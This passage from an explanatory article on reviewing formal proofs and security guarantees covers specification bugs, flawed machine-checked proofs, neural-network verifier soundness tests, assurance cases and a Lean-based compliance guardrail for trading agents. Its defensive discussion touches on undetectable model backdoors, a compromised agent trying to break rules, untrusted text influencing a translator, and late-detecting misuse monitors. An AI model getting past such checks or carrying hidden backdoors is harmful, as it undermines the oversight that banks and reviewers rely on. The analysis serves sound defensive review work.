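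The researchers tested 14 specifications. Eight were small examples, mostly with deliberate errors, and six came from real verified projects. They found ten bugs in the real projects, at least one in each, and the developers confirmed them.

| Project | Bugs | What gave the first hint |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logic problems | 2 | Sanity checker |
| Amazon's encryption library for Dafny | 2 | Sanity checker |
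| A specification of Ethereum 2.0 | 1 | Sanity checker |
| QBFT, a blockchain agreement protocol | 3 | Proofs about examples |
| Distributed Validator, another Ethereum protocol | 1 | Mutation testing |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation testing |

Amazon's specification would have allowed an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message. The library's code appeared correct, but a later mistake could break it without the proof failing. The file server's developers already knew that its specification allowed a version that always returned an error.

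Across all the tests, 61 changed specifications still passed the proof, and Goldweber and colleagues class 13 of them as false alarms. Mutation testing was less precise on real systems than in these combined results. The three real projects in the table of results produced 25 of the 61, including all 13 false alarms, while the other 36 came from small examples that contained deliberate errors. Still, the researchers could diagnose each false alarm quickly, and they took only one or two hours to find and confirm the bug in daisy-nfsd. Large systems needed more computing, up to about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers.

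The bugs in QBFT are especially relevant to security because they concerned what an attacker could do. QBFT lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are hostile. The specification let a hostile computer copy signatures only from certain types of message, but a real one could copy them from any message it received. When the researchers added this ability to the specification, the safety proof failed.

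They then constructed an attack in the model, but it also relied on a second error in the specification, which let a hostile computer use honest computers' signatures without having received them. The attack shows that the original proof had passed only because one error hid the effect of another, but since it relies on the second error, it doesn't show that the real protocol is unsafe.

Mutation testing alone hadn't found this. It had shown that the proof still passed with an even weaker attacker, which the researchers counted as a false alarm because weakening an attacker never makes a system less safe. But it made them wonder whether the attacker was already too weak, so they wrote an example of something a hostile computer should be able to do.

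Testing can also help check specifications that language models write. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* tests Lean specifications against many generated examples. The method flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

### Axioms and code taken on trust

A proof assistant accepts some statements without proof, including axioms the developer adds and placeholders for missing steps, which Lean calls "sorry". Because a false axiom can make anything provable, a reviewer should list the axioms a theorem depends on and ask why each is believable. The list should also include functions that have a specification but no code, and files the build skips, as libcrux's build did.

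*Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* describes a project that makes such an audit easier. The project covers the cryptography behind private payments in the digital currency Zcash, and its author reports that no "sorry" placeholders remain in any of the six code repositories. The author also explains which statements remain as axioms and why. Without that explanation, the absence of placeholders would mean little, because a developer could replace each one with an axiom.

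A complete proof may still prove the wrong statement. The company Succinct used Claude models to write most of the Lean proofs for its VEIL protocol, and the proof assistant checked them. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any implementation. They publish the definitions and theorems in a form meant to help people compare them with the paper.

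The verification tools need testing as well. An easy check is to give them a false statement and confirm that they reject it. IronFleet's build tool would have failed this check whenever the underlying prover crashed, because it did not detect the error message and reported that the program had passed. This could happen in ordinary use, since one distribution of IronFleet included incompatible files that made the prover crash.

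Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the three systems, three were in verification tools and two in specifications. The other 11 were in or around the code that connects verified programs to the network and disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Several came from false assumptions, such as that the network never duplicates messages or that a disk write always finishes. In one system, a client could make the server run several commands with a single request, because the connecting code did not handle special characters in the client's data.

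The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. To see whether such bugs are common in unverified systems, they examined a year of reports about four of them and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs. They caution against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. For verified systems, they built a test kit that simulates events such as duplicate messages and interrupted disk writes, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs found in those systems.

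### A machine-checked proof with critical flaws

A zero-knowledge protocol lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone might prove that their bank balance exceeds a certain amount without revealing the balance. The protocol should also make it practically impossible to convince an honest recipient of a false statement.

In 2023, Dittmer, Eldefrawy and colleagues presented an implementation of the Line-Point Zero-Knowledge protocol. They had used the proof assistant EasyCrypt to prove that an attacker could not convince an honest recipient of a false statement and that a recipient could not recover the secret, and had then translated the result into a program. In *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) examined this supposedly high-assurance implementation and found that both attacks were possible.

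The first failure came from an incorrect proof that false statements would be rejected. EasyCrypt had accepted the proof, so a reviewer can't rely only on the message that a proof has passed. The second came from an inadequate definition of zero knowledge that the developers had inherited for this class of protocols. Listing axioms would not reveal such a problem, because the definition is part of the theorem's claim.

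The developers had based the EasyCrypt version on an earlier written proof and checked their work against it. Oechsner and colleagues also found a gap in that earlier proof. Depending on how one interprets the protocol and its security claim, a malicious recipient might be able to learn the secret.

The original developers had claimed formal guarantees for the program, so these flaws were hidden rather than disclosed as limits. But Vitor Pereira, one of those developers, co-wrote the audit. The audit recommends that reviewers examine the models and assumptions behind machine-checked proofs, and that developers make them easier to understand.

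### Planted counterexamples for neural-network verifiers

A reviewer often cannot independently check whether a neural network certificate is correct. If one verifier certifies a claim that other tools can neither prove nor refute with a counterexample, that verifier may be better than the others, or it may have a bug.

At the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, a tool called Marabou certified every case in one set of networks, and no other tool could find a counterexample. Marabou's certificates later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

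Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of tests for verifiers with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong label at particular points but resist attacks elsewhere nearby. They kept only the points that strong automated attacks failed to find, which left 206 planted counterexamples. Any verifier that certifies one of those cases is wrong. The benchmark also includes ordinary cases, so a verifier can't do well by certifying nothing.

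Three well-known verifiers issued false certificates. In one configuration, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified 10 of the 206 cases, while the 2023 version of Marabou certified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none, but this doesn't prove that they are sound, since each test covers only a few kinds of network.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a software library that made a false assumption about average pooling, an operation that replaces groups of neighbouring values with their average. The library assumed that the groups never overlapped. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Two verifiers agreeing is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

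The competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that version has a counterexample, so a tool that claims to have verified one probably has a bug. The 2026 rules give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. But when tools disagree, the organisers treat a certificate as wrong only if someone produces a valid counterexample. Planted counterexamples help because ordinary searches may never find one.

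Even checking a counterexample is difficult when it lies close to the boundary between two labels. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that earlier rules allowed small numerical errors, so a certificate and a counterexample for the same case could both count as correct. The organisers now require the input to meet the specification exactly and run the network with fixed software. If the output meets the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't be used against other tools. The organisers acknowledge that a borderline result may still depend on how a computer rounds its calculations.

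### A certificate that could not fail

A verifier can also correctly prove a claim that is too weak to matter. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) studies programs that read brain signals and could eventually let people control a prosthetic limb or communicate. One of them, a small neural network called EEGNet, is designed to identify which of four movements a person is imagining.

For each network, Bindra calculated a number L that limits how quickly the output scores can change as the input changes. If an attacker changes the input by at most ε, the scores can move by at most L × ε. This certificate held for all nine people in the study at every size of change tested. But when ε was 0.25, an attack reduced average accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

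Limiting how far the scores move doesn't by itself guarantee the label. As with Murray's floating-point certifier, the margin between the highest score and the others must also be large enough:

> margin > √2 × L × ε

The factor √2 appears because an attacker can lower the right score and raise a wrong one at the same time. Suppose L is 100, ε is 0.25 and the margin is 2. The certificate correctly limits how far the scores can move to 25, but it guarantees the label only if the margin is above about 35.

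Bindra also found that no correct answer met the stricter condition for any nonzero ε. A certificate for the label would therefore never have been issued, so it could not have given the user false assurance. The weaker certificate was bound to pass, because any network satisfies a limit L calculated correctly from its own weights. A mutation test would have exposed this, because a network with random weights would also pass.

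The paper says that its method of calculating L is very cautious and that a tighter limit might certify some answers. Its summary is less careful, reporting a gap between certificates and accuracy in all three types of decoder tested. Attacks reduced the accuracy of all three, but according to the main text, the two older types had no such certificate. The study is good evidence that reviewers should ask what a certificate limits, but it doesn't show that certificates for labels fail.

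### Attackers that the specification cannot describe

Mutation testing can change or remove what a specification contains, but it can't add something the specification's model leaves out. seL4's confidentiality proof covered a demanding property, and a reviewer could have made the proof fail by damaging the kernel in any of many ways. None of those changes would have added the exclusive monitor, a processor record through which two programs could have communicated, because the model had no way to describe it.

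Automatic checks can also miss a mismatched threat model in an image classifier with a certified radius. Planted counterexamples can show whether its certificates are correct within that radius, and a vacuity check can show whether the classifier ever changes its answer. A traffic-sign classifier could pass both checks even if its likely attacker would use a sticker and have no reason to stay within the radius. The researchers who found that QBFT's specification assumed too weak an attacker did so by comparing it with what they already knew a hostile computer could do. No automatic check can supply that knowledge, so none can determine whether a true, non-vacuous claim covers the right attacker.

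## Reviewing a guarantee against the attacker it names

Deciding whether a proof covers the right attacker takes judgement, but reviewers can record that judgement in a form others can check. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) quotes a definition of an assurance case as a "set of auditable claims, arguments, and evidence" that a system meets particular requirements. Standards for aircraft software and road vehicles encourage these cases to support certification. Researchers now write safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for advanced AI.

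### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the parts of an assurance case. A claim states a property, such as "The train is safe". Evidence establishes a relevant fact, and an argument connects that fact to the claim. Side claims state the argument's assumptions. A defeater is a doubt about any of these parts, recorded so that somebody has to answer it.

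A formal proof is one piece of evidence in such a case. Suppose a company says that stickers can't fool its traffic-sign classifier and supports this with a certified radius.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No sticker covering 2% of the image can make the classifier misread a stop sign |
| Evidence | A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 |
| Argument | No change smaller than the radius can alter the label |
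| Side claim | Any such sticker changes the image by less than 0.64 |
| Defeater | In a 224 by 224 image, such a sticker covers about 3,000 colour values, and changing each by half its range gives a distance of 27 |

The certificate is correct and the argument is valid, but the side claim is wrong by a factor of more than 40, so the case doesn't support what the company says about stickers. An advertisement that mentioned only the certificate would omit the side claim.

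*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter way of writing these cases, in which engineers actively search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) and record them, because people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. It claims that a completed case that does this establishes its "soundness and indefeasibility". That claim is too strong, because the record contains only the doubts that someone thought of. seL4's developers recorded a doubt about unused registers on future processors, but the leak was in a processor they had already verified.

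Some defeaters have no full answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Part of that case relies on incident monitoring, which might detect misuse too late. The published case leaves open whether its authors would fix this or accept it as a residual doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers ignore residual doubts while they weigh the evidence, so if this one were accepted, they would assess only whether monitoring can detect misuse. A monitor that detected every theft a day late could then score well. The doubt about timing should therefore appear next to the claim, where readers will see it.

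Reviewers can also calculate how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. A common measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

> weight = log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

Evidence that is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false has a weight of 2.3, using natural logarithms. The certificate's weight for the claim about stickers is close to zero, because a network is about as likely to have a certified radius of 0.64 if stickers fool it as if they don't. These probabilities are usually expert estimates, but even rough ones show that a proof can be certain and still provide almost no evidence for the claim it is cited to support.

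### Writing the threat model first

A reviewer should write down the threat model before reading the proof. Reading the theorem first makes it easy to consider only the attacker it describes.

The reviewer lists what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and can do, and then looks for the part of the theorem that covers each item. If the theorem does not cover an item, and the developers say the system resists that attacker, there is a mismatch. The reviewer then asks what makes each of the theorem's assumptions true.

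Six questions help with both steps. Each rests on published work, although none of these works presents them as a checklist.

1. Who chooses the inputs? NIST's classification of attacks treats control over inputs, training data and source code as separate abilities.
2. Who supplied the model? Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor that its customer can't detect.
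3. What can the attacker observe? Murray and van Oorschot examined this for the ARMv7 isolation theorem and found that its attacker has no clock.
4. What lies outside the verification boundary? Kobeissi found most of the vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries there.
5. Who enforces each assumption? Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by whether the defender can enforce them.
6. What happens when an assumption fails? GitHub's documentation for its agents warns that a failure in the lowest layer can undo the guarantees above it.

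The answers should stay attached to the result when other people reuse it. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable record for each safety result, which lets a company's software block a release automatically. The record contains the property's name and description, the metric, the score, the evidence and the context. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 85% under a standard set of attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The context lists the type of network, the dataset and the software version, but gives no reason to expect an attacker to stay within that limit. A rule that requires 80% would approve this classifier even for a service whose attackers use stickers.

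Zhao also gives rules for combining records. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, the suggested "conservative" score for the pair is the lower one, 0.6. But the first model might fail on 20% of the images and the second on a different 40%. Both would then resist attack on only 40% of the images, and the vote could be split on the other 60%. The safe score is therefore 0.4, so a reviewer has to check how a system combines its guarantees as well as each guarantee.

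### A trading agent behind a Lean proof

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a guardrail for AI agents in finance that offers "cryptographic-level compliance certainty". The design has two stages.

First, a bank's compliance officers write a policy in English, such as a ban on trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the policy into rules in Lean, and the bank stores them once they compile. Later, when the agent proposes a trade, a program called the Orchestrator combines its details with current figures such as available capital. Lean then checks whether the trade satisfies the rules. The guarantee amounts to:

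> The gateway carries out an action only if Lean accepts a proof that the action, as the Orchestrator describes it, satisfies the stored rules.

The paper assumes that the language model proposing the trades is already compromised, so the guarantee covers an agent that tries to break the rules as well as one that someone has tricked. The gateway fails safely by blocking any trade whose proof Lean can't verify.

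Now suppose the reviewer has written down an attacker who wants the bank to exceed its capital limit.

| What the attacker can do | What the design offers | Does the proof cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent propose any trade | A proof for every trade | Yes, as far as the stored rules go |
| Influence the translation into Lean | A fixed table of terms, and removal of untrusted text | No |
| Corrupt the price or the capital figure | No stated protection | No |
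| Send a trade without using the gateway | The gateway, if it is the only route | No, but the bank can enforce this |
| Run hostile code in one of the agent's tools | A WebAssembly sandbox | No |

Rashie clearly discloses the second gap, calling the translation the system's "primary vulnerability" and explaining that a malicious translation could make Lean approve a forbidden action. Rashie is less careful in an earlier passage, which concludes that the risk of "hallucinated compliance" is effectively neutralised because Aristotle's output is correct "relative to the formalized problem statement", but that correctness doesn't help if the statement is wrong.

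The translation can go wrong without any attacker. The example policy has at least three readings, which would give a bank with $100 million available in the morning very different protection.

| Reading of the 10% limit | Most the agent can spend in ten trades |
|---|---|
| Each trade, compared with the morning's capital | $100 million |
| Each trade, compared with the capital still left | $65 million |
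| All the day's trades together | $10 million |

All three readings would compile in Lean. Lean rejects false proofs, but a policy is a definition, and a wrong definition can still be consistent. The proposed table of terms stops a synonym from changing a rule's meaning, but all three readings can use the same terms. The paper's plan for a trial period is more useful, because people would compare Lean's decisions with those of human compliance reviewers before the system could block anything. They would probably notice the first reading if the agent often made several large trades in a day. Agreement on ordinary trades would be weaker evidence about trades chosen by an attacker.

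The paper is inconsistent about who chooses the translator's inputs. In the description of the design, Aristotle translates only the bank's own policies, before any trading begins. In the section on security, however, the Orchestrator must remove untrusted text before it reaches the translator, which implies that outside text could get there. An attacker who writes a web page or an email matters much more in the second version.

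Harmonic supplies the translator, which also matters for regulation. The paper relies on a US rule that requires a broker's risk controls to be under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker would have trouble showing that it has such control if it stored another company's translation as soon as the translation compiled. Before storing the Lean rules, its own staff could read them and test them on a few examples, such as a second $10 million trade on the same day.

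The Orchestrator's figures are also outside the boundary. The paper's example is an order for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price, so the order contains no price. If a faulty data feed gives $180 a share when the real price is $220, Lean correctly approves a $9 million trade, and the bank spends $11 million.

The paper doesn't specify what an attacker can observe, but the system it describes is designed to reveal some of its rules. When the system refuses a loan, a language model explains which rule the application failed, for example that debt must be below 43% of income. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons. An applicant who learns the limit may be tempted to report slightly less debt, so the lender needs to verify the figures independently of the proof.

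The sandbox uses WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside a restricted area of memory. Rashie calls the sandbox "mathematically secure" and cites a blog post about ways to run untrusted code. The paper doesn't support the phrase with a theorem or model, or specify an attacker. It does list sensible protections: a program can't read memory outside its own block, its call stack is separate from its data, and by default it has no access to files or the network.

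These protections depend on the runtime that enforces them and on everything underneath it. The paper criticises Docker containers for sharing the host's kernel, but a WebAssembly runtime normally runs on a kernel too. The claim about memory, like the array example from Murray and van Oorschot, can be true of the program's own steps and still fail to cover what a processor does speculatively.

A larger problem is that the sandbox confines code but does not stop approved trades from losing the bank money. The paper says that if an attacker got a malicious proof past Lean, the resulting execution would remain "permanently trapped" in the sandbox. But the gateway is designed to send every approved trade to the market. The paper mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of an unchecked algorithm. That algorithm caused the loss by sending orders,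 so a sandbox that let its orders through would not have prevented it.

Rashie reports no measurements of the design. The quoted speed of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, and is the time taken to run a Lean model on an input, not to check a proof. According to the conclusion, institutions using the design would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions that the translation is a weak point. The design could still be valuable to a bank that has simple limits and worries about a hijacked agent, provided that people check the translated rules and the data.

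### How well reviewers do

People miss things when they read specifications, as when manual inspection failed to catch the vacuous specification at Notional Finance. Researchers have tried to automate parts of the review. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* was an early test of whether a language model could write useful defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites later work on having language models review whole assurance cases.

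*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a related kind of judgement. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, AI models predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

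The 77% figure for human agreement applies to relatively easy pairs. When researchers worked alone, their preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussing the pairs and keeping only strongly confident judgements raised this to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement further. They think 77% slightly underestimates human agreement on the remaining pairs, because researchers use the scoring scale differently.

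Fable 5's score of 60% is also weak evidence of skill. The paper tested 19 models, and the other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing. If 19 models had fixed preferences unrelated to the researchers', the best of them would still score about 60% on average, assuming the models and pairs are independent. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

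In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems, and so could a written threat model that two people compare with the theorem. Another 23% arose from different expectations about how AI systems behave. These disagreements are harder to settle by rereading, and they resemble disagreements about domain hypotheses, such as whether hardware will meet its specification.

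The models had their own biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs they tested. A model reviewing a security proof might similarly rate a paper highly for addressing the right threat without checking whether the theorem covers it.

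A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion, estimating that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The paper's schedule matches that estimate, with 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. By comparison, Benjamin Pierce needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem.

TASTE measured preferences between proposals for research that nobody had yet done, so the preferences could not be checked against a correct answer. It did not test whether anyone can find a gap between a proof and a threat model. Such a gap is often easier to confirm, because a reviewer can point to an ability of the attacker that the theorem does not cover. Researchers could directly measure how well reviewers find these gaps by removing an attacker from the threat model of a sound proof, leaving the advertised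 claim unchanged, and counting how many reviewers notice.
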